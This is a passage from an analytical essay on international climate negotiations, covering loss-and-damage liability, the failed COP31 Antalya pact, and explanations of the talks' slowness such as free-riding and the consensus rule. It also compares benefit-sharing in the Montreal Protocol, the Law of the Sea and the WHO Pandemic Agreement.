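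To hold another state liable for its flood damage, Nepal would have to prove that climate change caused the damage and show how much of it was due to that state's unlawful conduct. World Weather Attribution, a research group, has partly addressed the first point by finding that warming had thinned the glaciers and thawed the frozen ground that held the mountainside together. Chhetri (2026), in *Nepal needs its own evidence for post-flood climate justice*, argues that Nepal needs more of its own research and data to make strong claims.

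If a court attributed half of the $2.7 billion loss to warming, and a tenth of that warming to one state's breaches, the state would owe $135 million. That is about six times what the fund set aside and a sixth of all the money ever pledged to it. Both fractions are invented, and a court would struggle to settle on either. But the example covers only one flood and one defendant, so large emitters' total liability could be higher, which helps explain why they prefer a voluntary fund.

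### Whether the opinion has reopened the question

The opinion has reopened the question in courts and at the UN General Assembly, but so far it has changed little in the climate talks. As an advisory opinion, it is not binding. Nepal could not simply sue a large emitter in The Hague, because the Court hears disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and the United States, China and Russia have no general acceptance in force. National courts may matter more. *Climate*, a summary from the UN information centre UNRIC, counts nearly 3,000 climate lawsuits in some 60 countries where judges could draw on the opinion.

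In February 2026 Vanuatu introduced a draft General Assembly resolution that demanded full compensation, according to the headline of PINA's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). After long discussion and several proposed amendments, the Assembly adopted a resolution on 20 May by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those against. China voted in favour. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* quotes a campaigner, Vishal Prasad, who sees the resolution as opening "a new pathway to chase accountability". The resolution requires the Secretary-General to report on compliance with the ICJ's opinion for the session that begins in September 2027.

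Saudi Arabia wants developed countries to pay into the fund as a legal obligation under the climate treaties, which would cost Saudi Arabia nothing. But it opposed a resolution backing an opinion under which fossil fuel producers could be liable. The G77's unity on funding may therefore not extend to liability.

At COP31 in Antalya, Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, asked for a cover decision that would welcome the ICJ's advisory opinion, fully fund the loss and damage fund and speed up the move away from fossil fuels, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026). The main political text failed, so the parties did not take up his proposal there.

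The parties did adopt a separate decision on the fund. Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, describes how the text became weaker. An early draft asked the fund's board to prioritize rapid payments and consider triggers that would release money after an extreme event. China wanted a deadline, so that the next disaster would not require another emergency meeting. The EU objected to "micro-managing" the board, and New Zealand thought it was too early for guidance because the board had not yet approved its first funding requests. The final text only encourages the board to learn from its early experience, including its response to Nepal.

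The parties also weakened the language on money. The least developed countries wanted to call on developed countries for "new substantial, predictable and grant-based contributions". A weaker version recognised the importance of adequate and predictable resources, and the parties dropped even that. The EU's point about the board has some merit, since the board could still create a rapid payment system on its own. But the board cannot make donors contribute, and the parties passed up a chance to press them.

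### Whether the dispute delayed emission cuts

The dispute seems mostly to have been separate from the talks on emission cuts. In Paris the parties settled the liability question during the conference and adopted the treaty only a day late. In Sharm el-Sheikh the EU tried to trade the fund for stronger language on emissions, but the parties agreed to the fund without that language. If the fund had been the obstacle to stronger language, the emissions text should have become stronger once donors gave way. In Antalya the pact failed over fossil fuels and finance, while the decisions on loss and damage passed. Carbon Brief reports that several climate-vulnerable countries joined the EU and the UK in rejecting the pact.

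The governments that most want compensation also tend to want the deepest emissions cuts. Vanuatu asked for both in the same speech. It would gain little by delaying a text on fossil fuels to get more money for the loss and damage fund, because its losses grow as the sea rises. In this respect, loss and damage differs from the finance disputes in which Saudi Arabia plays a leading role.

The dispute still took up ministers' time and attention, especially in Sharm el-Sheikh, where the fund dominated the final days. It may also have made large emitters more cautious about binding targets. If a state can owe reparation for breaching a duty, a binding target gives claimants a clearer duty to cite than a target the state sets for itself. That incentive is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the US Senate's opposition to binding cuts, which began for other reasons and was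 enough to keep them out of a treaty.

The liability exclusion probably helped the talks on emissions, because the United States would not have accepted Article 8 without it, and the island states had made the article one of their main demands. The parties removed the question of fault but kept loss and damage in the treaty. Leaving it out might have lost them the support of the countries that pushed hardest for the 1.5°C goal.

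## How much of the slowness came from disputes over shares

Negotiators spent years on the two lists of countries, finance and liability, but that doesn't show that they would have moved faster without these disputes. Governments had other reasons to hold back, and if one of those reasons was enough to stop a deal, a treaty without those subjects would have stalled too.

### Free-riding

Economists most often blame the slowness on free-riding. A country bears the full cost of its emission cuts while most of the benefit goes to others, so it would rather leave the cutting to them. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and one country suffers 10% of that. The country gains $20 from each tonne it avoids, so it will make only the cuts that cost less than that, although the world would gain from any cut costing less than $200 a tonne.

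Even when two governments agree completely on how to split the work, each will still be tempted to leave its part undone, so this problem is separate from a dispute over shares.

The Paris Agreement allows a rough test. Since 2015 governments have set their own targets, so they no longer need to agree on who should cut how much. If that dispute had been the main obstacle to deeper cuts, pledges should have become much deeper once it ended. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023) cites a UN tally from the early 2020s under which global emissions would rise 13.7% by 2030 even if every government kept its pledge. The 1.5°C goal called for a cut of about 45%. Governments have since submitted stronger plans. Free-riding would produce pledges as weak as the earlier ones, but so would poorer governments holding back until donors paid, as many say they are.

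In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, the political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) doubt that free-riding explains much. They reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and judged the evidence weak for such an influential theory. They argued that free-riding governments would cut emissions more when others did, and would do little until a treaty stopped others from shirking, but they found neither pattern.

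Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, answer that the standard models predict neither pattern. The country in the example makes its cheap cuts without any treaty, and it doesn't respond to other countries' cuts because cutting a tonne is still worth $20 to it whatever they do. Free-riding predicts that the cuts costing between $20 and $200 will be missing, and checking which governments passed climate laws can't reveal that. In their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintain the view stated in the title. The critics seem right about the test, but its failure to refute free-riding is not evidence that free-riding caused the delays.

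### Winners and losers inside countries

Aklin and Mildenberger think the main conflict is domestic. A carbon price hurts coal miners and steelworks and helps solar installers, and a government's policy depends on which side has more power at the time.

This domestic fight is also over shares, and their subtitle calls it "distributive conflict", but it is evidence against keeping redistribution out of treaties. The miner and the solar installer live in the same country, and they will go on fighting whether or not a UN treaty includes payments to Bangladesh. Robert Byrd, who sponsored the Senate resolution that kept the United States out of Kyoto, represented West Virginia, a coal state. The exemption for China and India gave him a good argument, but coal-state senators would have had reason to oppose binding cuts even without it.

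Domestic politics also limits what a government can gain by attaching conditions to its pledges. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten large emitting countries on how one government's public pledges affect opinion elsewhere. Only unconditional pledges raised support abroad. A government that offers to cut emissions if others pay may strengthen its bargaining position, but it does little to help people in donor countries who want their own governments to do more.

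### Changes of government in Washington

Republican presidents have taken the United States out of a climate agreement three times. George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. Donald Trump left Paris in November 2020 and, after Joe Biden rejoined, left again in January 2026.

Both presidents complained about shares. Bush objected to the exemption for developing countries, and Trump said in 2017 that the Paris Agreement favoured other countries at American expense. But the United States had chosen its own Paris target, and the treaty doesn't require it to pay any specific sum, so it is hard to see which clause negotiators could have deleted to keep the country in under Trump. The terms also stayed the same while the country left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026, each time after a change of president.

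These exits slowed other governments down. Kyoto could not enter into force until Russia ratified it, and Canada and Japan did not want to accept a second round of targets while the United States had none. *COP30 finally delivered a deal* (2025), an opinion piece in the Cyprus Mail, attributes the weak outcome of the 2025 conference in Belém partly to the absence of American pressure. According to the piece, the EU was too divided to replace that pressure, and China, India, Saudi Arabia and Russia got what they wanted. This is one commentator's view, and the United States had often used its influence to weaken texts. But its absence also makes the dispute over money worse, because the remaining donors must pay more or the recipients must accept less.

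### Fossil fuel producers and the consensus rule

Oil exporters have resisted since the first COP, where they opposed voting on matters of substance. At Belém, dozens of governments backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels but could not get it into the decision. According to Carbon Brief's *COP30 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Belém*, they settled for the conference president's offer of "roadmaps" outside the formal UN process.

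The consensus rule doesn't cause these disagreements, but it lets a few governments turn a disagreement on any subject into a delay. A climate treaty negotiated by consensus would have given Saudi Arabia a veto over fossil fuel provisions even if the treaty had not covered finance.

### The collapse in Antalya

The 2026 conference was due to end on Friday 20 November and ran until Sunday, which made it the longest COP ever. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, wanted a "cover decision", an optional overall political text accompanying the decisions on individual agenda items.

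The final draft of this text, the Antalya pact, reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and acknowledged that the world would probably overshoot it (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). It also aimed for electricity to supply 35% of final energy use by 2035. It did not call for a move away from fossil fuels, although the first draft had, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026). Later versions recalled the 2023 Dubai decision without naming the fuels.

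The EU, the UK, Panama and others rejected the text. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, speaking for the EU, called the omission "unconscionable". Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) counts at least 32 countries that rejected the text. If that figure counts the EU's 27 members separately, it could include as few as four countries besides them and the UK.

Chatterjee and Kung, whose report for the Third World Network blames the EU, rely heavily on unnamed negotiators for their account of the closed-door talks. They write that the presidency had released no texts since Thursday. On Saturday evening the EU, joined by some small island states and least developed countries, told the presidency that it would reject any outcome without the Brazilian roadmap on fossil fuels. Negotiators from the Like-Minded group and the Arab Group then asked the Australians to leave out anything that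 lacked consensus. Some negotiators from the island states and the least developed countries joined them, so those two blocs were split. One negotiator suggested that the presidency put the disputed points in a declaration of its own, which would need no one's consent. Many developing countries said in the closing session that they would have adopted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports a third version from sources in the presidency. They said Turkey wrote three compromise texts to bring the EU and the Arab Group together, and that the EU raised objections over trade after Saudi Arabia accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions. If that is true, the last obstacle was partly distributive after all. Developing countries want limits on measures such as the EU's carbon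 border levy, which charges importers for the emissions behind their goods, and the dispute is over who should bear that cost. But the presidency had an incentive to blame others for the failed summit, and the EU publicly attributed its objections to fossil fuels.

The press was just as divided over who was to blame. In Carbon Brief's survey, some outlets blamed oil-rich states and others blamed Europe's reluctance to pay. But none of the three detailed accounts describes developing countries blocking the pact to get more money.

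Some negotiators told the presidency they feared signals that would hurt their economies, and one pointed out that the EU itself had turned to Africa for gas. Money might have eased such fears, but none of the accounts mentions an offer to replace lost income.

It is also unclear whether voting would have saved the stronger text. The EU's side claimed the support of 130 countries, but Chatterjee and Kung reply that the groups opposed to the roadmap include more than 100 developing countries. Together these figures exceed the Convention's 198 parties, so they can't both describe positions on the same proposal. Some governments were probably willing to repeat the Dubai wording but not to endorse the roadmap. Under the two-thirds rule that the parties never adopted, a proposal would need 132 votes if every party voted, so even the 130 countries claimed by the EU's side would have been slightly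 too few.

The presidency counted 36 items on which the parties did agree. The table combines its list with the one in Chatterjee and Kung.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Climate finance work programme | Agreed for 2027–2028 |
| Adaptation Fund | Agreed; it will serve only the Paris Agreement, and developing countries keep a majority on its 17-member board |
| Aligning finance flows with low emissions | Agreed |
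| Just transition (help for workers and communities as economies change) | Extended by three years, with a new mechanism to follow in stages |
| Global goal on adaptation | Agreed; a task force will improve the indicators |
| National adaptation plans, technology, carbon markets, loss and damage | Agreed |
| Mitigation work programme | Not agreed; moved to 2027 |
| Guidance on national climate plans | Not agreed; moved to 2027 |
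| How the COP takes decisions | Not agreed; moved to 2027 |
| Effects of climate policies on other countries' economies | Not agreed |
| Guidance to the Global Environment Facility, which funds projects in developing countries | Not agreed |

In Antalya, the two items that deal most directly with emission cuts both failed, while most of the finance items passed. That is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if arguments over money had been the main obstacle. But this is only one conference, and the finance decisions passed partly because they committed donors to so little.

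### Experiments with unequal players

In a game where a group must pay to avert a shared loss, experimenters can change how unequal the players are and run the game again, which nobody can do with the countries at a real COP.

In a 2011 version, 240 students played in groups of six. Each had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they faced a 50% chance of losing it all. The experimenters set the contributions for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, everyone paid €2 each time. In the unequal groups, three players paid €4 each time and three paid nothing, so half the group began the fourth round with €28 and the other half with €40. The richer players had more because they had not yet paid, much as industrial countries grew rich while emitting freely. Players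 in some groups could also make non-binding announcements of how much they planned to give.

| Share of groups that reached the target | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements | 50% | 20% |
| Non-binding announcements | 70% | 60% |

Unequal groups failed more often, and letting the players talk removed most of the difference. But each condition had only ten groups, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 50% and 20% about one time in three. The unequal groups that succeeded tended to even out their wealth as the game went on, and their rich players signalled early that they would give more.

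Malthouse and colleagues recruited 240 people online for a game in which each group of four had two players with £20 and two with £10. The group had to contribute £30 in total to avoid a 50% risk of losing whatever they had left. The researchers told some groups that the richer players had earned their money in an arithmetic task, some that they had won it in a lottery, and some that it was one or the other. Three-quarters of the groups in the first two conditions reached the target, as did 90% of those left uncertain, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment had no groups whose players started with equal amounts, so it can't show whether inequality lowered the success rate.

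Before the game, the players said on average that a fair contribution was £7.50 from a rich player and about £4 from a poor one. If everyone had paid that, a group would have raised about £23. On average, rich and poor players each paid about £2 more than those amounts, and the extra £2 was about twice as large a share of a poor player's money as of a rich player's.

| Average share of wealth contributed | Rich players | Poor players |
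|---|---|---|
| Groups that succeeded | 49.4% | 67.8% |
| Groups that failed | 40.6% | 40.0% |

So the successful groups ended up more unequal than the failed ones, the reverse of the 2011 pattern. Players also tended to favour rules that suited them. About 32% of the rich thought the poor should give a larger share of their wealth, compared with 15% of the poor.

*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) offers a reason why inequality makes cooperation harder. The experiments covered 16 versions of a repeated game with more than 1,600 people. In one version, two players share 48 coins a round, and each earns a reward of 20 coins if together they pay in at least 24. When both have 24 coins, the obvious split is 12 each. When one has 36 and the other 12, they could pay equal amounts, which would take everything the poorer player has, or each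 pay half of what they have, which is 18 and 6. The richer player could also pay all 24, leaving both with 12 coins, but would then be paying 24 to gain 20. Each of these rules is fair in some sense, and players who expect different ones can miss the target even though both want to reach it.

Unequal pairs earned less in this game. But when the researchers removed the threshold, so that every coin paid in added a little to the reward, groups earned most when the richer players were also the more productive contributors. The harm from inequality therefore depends on the threshold. Climate damage is partly gradual, since each increment of warming adds to it, but some parts of the climate system may also tip suddenly. The experiments that best support the worry about unequal players may thus overstate it for climate.

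The experiments also give little support to the advice to leave redistribution off the agenda. The experimenters varied how rich the players were, not whether they could discuss payments. Governments that leave redistribution off the agenda remain as unequal as before, and in the 2011 game talking helped.

### Whether refusing to share also causes delay

In their 2007 book, *A Climate of Injustice*, the sociologist J. Timmons Roberts and the political scientist Bradley Parks argue that inequality shapes how poor countries see every negotiation. Governments that have watched rich countries break promises on aid and trade expect the same on climate, so they suspect even a reasonable offer is a trick and hold out. Roberts and Parks therefore want rich countries to make costly gestures first, to show they are sincere. On this view, a donor that refuses to discuss money in order to save time ends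 up prolonging the talks.

Distrust can narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, even if nobody asks for more. In the two-state example from the bargaining section, the poor state loses $10 billion by joining without payment, and the rich state would pay up to $60 billion. If the poor state expects to receive only a quarter of what the rich state promises, it will refuse any promise below $40 billion. If it expects less than a sixth, it will refuse even $60 billion, the most the rich state would be willing to honour in full.

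The $100 billion arrived late and new pledges fell in 2026, which gives recipients grounds for such doubts. Gabbatiss and Lempriere report that many diplomats at the Bonn session in June 2026 lamented weakened trust in the UN process as a whole, though this is broader than trust in donors.

The timing fits the thesis only in part. The parties adopted their strongest language on fossil fuels in Dubai in 2023, before the OECD had confirmed that donors had met the $100 billion goal, and the failures at Belém and in Antalya came afterwards. If late payment were the main cause, the order should have been reversed. But in Dubai governments had also approved the loss and damage fund on the opening day, and several pledged money to it at once. Roberts and Parks recommend early gestures of this kind, and a stronger emissions text followed within two weeks. One conference can't settle the matter, and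 the United States was also still taking part in the talks that year.

The distrust thesis is hard to test because a government that distrusts donors and one that simply wants more money both refuse the first offer. Their behavior would differ after donors had paid in full and on time under rules that recipients accepted, which donors have not yet done.

### What held up the main episodes

Disputes between governments over shares best explain the twenty years of deadlock over who must cut emissions, although the US Senate had a second objection that changing the lists of countries required to cut would not have resolved. Since Paris, disputes over shares have mostly taken up days at the start of a session or months on a finance item. Producers' resistance under the consensus rule better explains the failures over fossil fuels, and a treaty that involved no money would have faced it too.

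| Episode | One explanation | Rival explanation | How well the evidence separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No voting rule, since 1995 | Oil exporters wanted to be able to block decisions | Donors and recipients disagreed over who controls the money | Fairly well; Depledge's history points mainly to the exporters |
| United States stays out of Kyoto, 1997–2001 | The treaty exempted China and India | Binding cuts threatened US industries | Poorly; the Senate raised both objections at once |
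| No binding treaty in Copenhagen, 2009 | Large developing countries refused binding targets | The United States could not bind itself either | Poorly; either refusal would have been enough |
| Finance goal in Baku, settled about 33 hours late, 2024 | Developing countries asked for more than donors could pay | Donors hid their offer until the last days | Well that money was the cause, poorly on who was to blame |
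| Agenda dispute in Bonn, 2025 | The Like-Minded group reopened a finance deal | Donors avoided discussing their legal duty to pay | Well that shares were the cause, though trade and finance are hard to separate |
| No fossil fuel text at Belém, 2025 | Producers refused it | The EU was divided and the United States absent | Partly; the second may explain why the producers' refusal was enough |
| Antalya pact, 2026 | Oil producers kept fossil fuels out | The EU overplayed its hand, or balked at the trade provisions | Well enough to rule out a demand for money as the immediate cause, poorly on trade |

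## Other treaties in which benefits were shared

The climate record cannot show how talks would go if donors paid reliably, but governments have written payments or other benefits into treaties on other subjects. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 governs shipping, fishing and mining at sea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. The Pandemic Agreement, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2025, covers preparing for and responding to pandemics.

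| Treaty | What members agreed to share | Who asked for it | How long it took | What happened to the core rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Extra time, then money and technology | Developing countries, led by China and India | 15 months from China's proposal of a fund to its creation | Members tightened them at the same meeting |
| Law of the Sea | Seabed mining revenue and technology | Developing countries | 9 years to adopt, 12 more to enter into force | Rules on shipping and fishing held, but states rewrote the mining rules |
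| Pandemic Agreement | Vaccines, tests and treatments | Developing countries, led by the Africa Group | Over 3 years to adopt, with an annex still unfinished | Not yet in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Peaceful nuclear technology | States without nuclear weapons | Under 3 years from the first US draft to signature | Held, with a few exceptions |

### Paying the extra cost of protecting the ozone layer

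In the 1980s, manufacturers used CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase them out, provided they used less than 300 grams of the controlled chemicals per person a year. It also promised help with new technology, but in vague terms that many of these governments did not trust.

Developing countries' complaint about CFCs resembled the one they later made about climate. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). China and India refused to join the Montreal Protocol unless industrialised countries paid the full cost of switching away from CFCs. Both countries used few CFCs at the time, but they had 35% of the world's population and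 their industries were growing. Even if China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had all complied with the Protocol, their growth could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level.

At a conference in London in early 1989, China proposed a fund that industrialised countries would finance. The parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund there in June 1990, with a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993 that would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Individual donors also made offers that depended on who joined. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, promised at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990).

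The fund covers "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the costs a country bears only because it is complying, and the parties decide which costs qualify. Suppose a refrigerator factory must spend $3 million on equipment that works without CFCs, but would have spent $1 million anyway to replace worn-out machines. The fund would pay the $2 million difference.

That formula sets the size of the payment, which the bargaining models do not determine. In the two-state example, a wide range of payments would satisfy both sides, but a rule that pays only the cost of complying sets the payment at $10 billion. The poor state gets none of the surplus, but there is much less to gain by holding out.

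The parties also limited how much donors could owe. They stated in the preamble to the amended Protocol that "the magnitude of funds necessary is predictable". They set the budget for three years at a time and divided it among donors using the scale for UN dues. One major potential donor, unnamed in the meeting report, insisted that the programme should create no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations. Seven donor countries and seven developing countries sit on the committee that runs the fund, and a contested decision needs a majority within each group. Governments could not agree on a voting rule of this kind for the climate talks.

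The Montreal Protocol's limits became stricter when its parties agreed to share benefits. The 1987 text had only required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs. At the London meeting in 1990, the parties agreed to cut use by 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, and to end it by 2000. They adopted these limits and the fund for developing countries together, by consensus.

### How China and India came to join

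India's delegate told the London meeting that the amended text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate made a similar promise. Pfluger writes that both countries signed that week, but the meeting report records only the promises. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. At their June 1991 meeting, the parties welcomed China's decision to join and raised the interim fund to $200 million, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament (1991). By then 17 countries had joined within a year, as UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* notes, on top of about 60 existing members.

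The Protocol also bans members from trading controlled chemicals, and some products that contain them, with non-members. Chinese refrigerator makers that exported to Europe therefore had a reason to want China to join. The fund's benefits were less obvious for India, where most users of the chemicals were small firms scattered across the country. Indian officials worried about "green imperialism", in which rich countries would use environmental rules to make poorer ones dependent on their chemicals. Pfluger concludes that India joined because membership was the best way to get the money and technology and avoid the trade limits.

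The trade limits had been in the text since 1987, but neither government was persuaded until donors agreed to pay. This suggests that the trade threat would not have been enough by itself. But the first trade bans took effect only in January 1990, at about the same time as the offer of money, so the timing cannot show how much each contributed.

### Thirty-five years of a working fund

Disputes over delivery began early. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) complained that India had received just over $10 million when it expected the fund to cover about $2 billion. India Environment Portal's *Monkeying with money* describes foreign companies that would share their CFC substitutes with Indian firms only in return for majority stakes in those firms. The parties nevertheless kept financing the fund, budgeting $540 million for 1997 to 1999 (UNEP, *Decision VIII/4*) and $490 million for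 2009 to 2011 (IISD, 2008). In 2023 they agreed on about $1 billion for the next three years, which Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund* calls the largest sum yet.

Because the fund already existed, the parties could use it for a new problem. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, they agreed to phase down HFCs, which had replaced CFCs. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they strongly warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the fund has approved plans worth $174.5 million in 91 countries and that almost all parties have met their first targets. Production and consumption of HFCs peaked worldwide in 2023 and fell in 2024.

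Before each funding round, an expert panel estimates how much developing countries will need, so governments argue over a range instead of starting from rival demands. For the latest round, covering 2027 to 2029, the panel put the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). In November 2026 the parties approved $695 million, as EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports. That is little more than half of the lowest estimate and about 30% less than the previous budget, which shows that a formula for costs does not ensure that donors will pay the amount it recommends.

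### Sharing the revenue of an industry that did not exist

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the deep seabed should belong to all of humanity. Geologists had found metal-rich nodules on the ocean floor, and developing countries feared that the few states able to reach them would take everything. They made the sharing of seabed wealth one of their main demands when a UN conference on the law of the sea opened in 1973.

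The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave developing countries much of what they had asked for. Under Part XI, a company that wanted to mine the international seabed had to apply to a new International Seabed Authority and identify two sites, one of which the Authority would keep. An arm of the Authority called the Enterprise could mine these reserved sites. Member states had to lend half the cost of its first mine without interest and guarantee its loans for the other half. If the Enterprise could not buy the technology it needed on the open market, the company had to sell it that technology on fair terms. The Convention also capped production to protect developing countries that mined the same metals on land. A later conference could change the mining rules without every member's consent.

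The United States objected to the forced sale of technology, the production cap, and the prospect of being bound by amendments it had not accepted. It called for a vote on the whole text in April 1982 and lost by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. President Reagan then refused to sign. Most other industrial countries stayed out too, and nearly all of the first 60 states to ratify were developing countries. The Convention entered into force in November 1994, twelve years after its adoption.

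By then few people expected anyone to mine the seabed soon, and many governments had lost faith in state-run enterprises. A supplementary agreement of July 1994 removed most of what the industrial states disliked. It cancelled the forced sale of technology, the production cap and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and it reserved a seat for the United States on the Authority's governing council. Developing countries kept the Authority, the reserved sites and the principle that the seabed's mineral wealth belongs to everyone. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996 and the United Kingdom in 1997.

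This is probably the best case for keeping redistribution out of a treaty. The sharing terms kept the main industrial states away for twelve years, and most of them joined within three years of the change. But removing the terms that Reagan had objected to was not enough to bring in the United States. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Convention.

The delay also did less harm than its length suggests. Governments were already following most of the Convention's other rules, such as the 12-mile limit for territorial waters and the 200-mile zone in which a coastal state controls fishing. Reagan announced in 1983 that the United States would respect most of them as customary law, and claimed a 200-mile zone. A country could therefore benefit from the rules it liked without accepting the rest. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials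 to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, which would bypass the Authority.

### Vaccines in return for virus samples

The Pandemic Agreement grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which developing countries waited for vaccines that rich ones had already bought. Many developing countries feared sharing samples of a dangerous virus and then being cut off from the products that companies made with those samples, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper. WHO's member states set up a negotiating body in December 2021 with a deadline of May 2024, but adopted the agreement a year late, on 20 May 2025. The United States took no part in the final negotiations, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* notes.

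Under Article 12, governments are to share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic and, "on an equal footing", to share the benefits. During a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to aim to make 20% of its output available to WHO. At least half of that must be donated, and WHO can buy the rest at affordable prices ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Think Global Health describes the 20% share as a central demand of the Africa Group.

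The negotiators left the details to an annex, including which pathogens count, who holds the data and what the manufacturers' contracts contain. This let them adopt the main text, but the agreement opens for signature only after governments adopt the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Sixty countries must then join before it takes effect, and Greenup and Morich (2025) warn in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that this could take years.

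Governments were due to finish the annex by May 2026, but on 22 May they gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, written for the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, says a special session could approve it sooner, though few negotiators expected one. At the end of a further round of talks from 2 to 13 November, member states recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, the agreement will open for signature about five and a half years after governments decided to negotiate it.

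Suppose a laboratory in Uganda sequences an unknown virus. Two competing proposals would handle the data differently. Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, the data would stay with Uganda or a regional centre, and a manufacturer would have to accept that centre's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before seeing the data. Under the EU's "hybrid" model, existing laboratories and databases would keep operating under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want. Buder's comparison suggests a narrower disagreement, since both models include binding contracts but differ on when a user's duty to share should begin. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that heavy terms at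 the earliest stage of research would slow research and drive companies to get their data elsewhere.

Pakistan's delegate answered that point in November, arguing that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

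The dispute now extends to the duty to share pathogens, the part of the agreement that protects everyone. Developed countries want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, published by Third World Network, that countries have not agreed whether sharing will be a legal obligation, because that depends on the benefits. One developing-country delegate told Ramakrishnan that his side could not accept the obligation while developed countries refused to share benefits in the early stages of an outbreak.

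The South Centre (2026), a policy organisation of developing countries, argues that the talks could have ended sooner if governments had started from those countries' proposals. This assumes the EU would have accepted the proposals, which is doubtful given its objections. Still, a party that refuses to share benefits can delay talks as easily as one that asks for them.

### The conditions under which payment helped

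Of these three treaties, only the Montreal Protocol became both broader and stricter because its members shared benefits. It had four features that might explain the difference.

| | Montreal Protocol from 1990 | Law of the Sea, 1982 text | Pandemic Agreement, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a limit on what payers owe? | Yes, a budget every three years | For some items, but not for technology | About 20% of output in a pandemic; other benefits remain open |
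| Does payment match the cost of complying? | Yes | No | No |
| Is a fund or other channel already delivering? | Yes, from 1991 | No | No |
| Does staying outside cost anything? | Yes, lost trade | Very little | Not yet clear |

A limit matters because a government that does not know its maximum bill has to plan for the worst. The donors in London knew they were risking at most $240 million over three years. American mining companies in 1982 could not tell which of their inventions they would have to sell, or what rules a future conference might write.

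Payments based on the cost of complying have an end point. Once a factory has stopped using CFCs, the fund owes it nothing more for that change. The sharing of seabed revenue and vaccines has no comparable link to cost. Governments chose a 20% share of vaccine production by bargaining, and the cost of sharing a virus sample does not explain why they chose that figure over 5% or 40%.

Once a fund is operating, recipients can check whether donors keep their word. This eases the distrust that can lead a poor state to refuse even a generous promise. Countries that joined the Protocol after 1991 could see the first projects under way.

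Trade limits raise the cost of refusing to join. If staying outside cost the poor state $15 billion in lost trade, it would join even without a payment, because joining costs it only $10 billion. Threatening trade limits without offering payments can look like coercion, which was India's objection. When combined with payments, the threat mostly deterred governments from holding out for a better offer.

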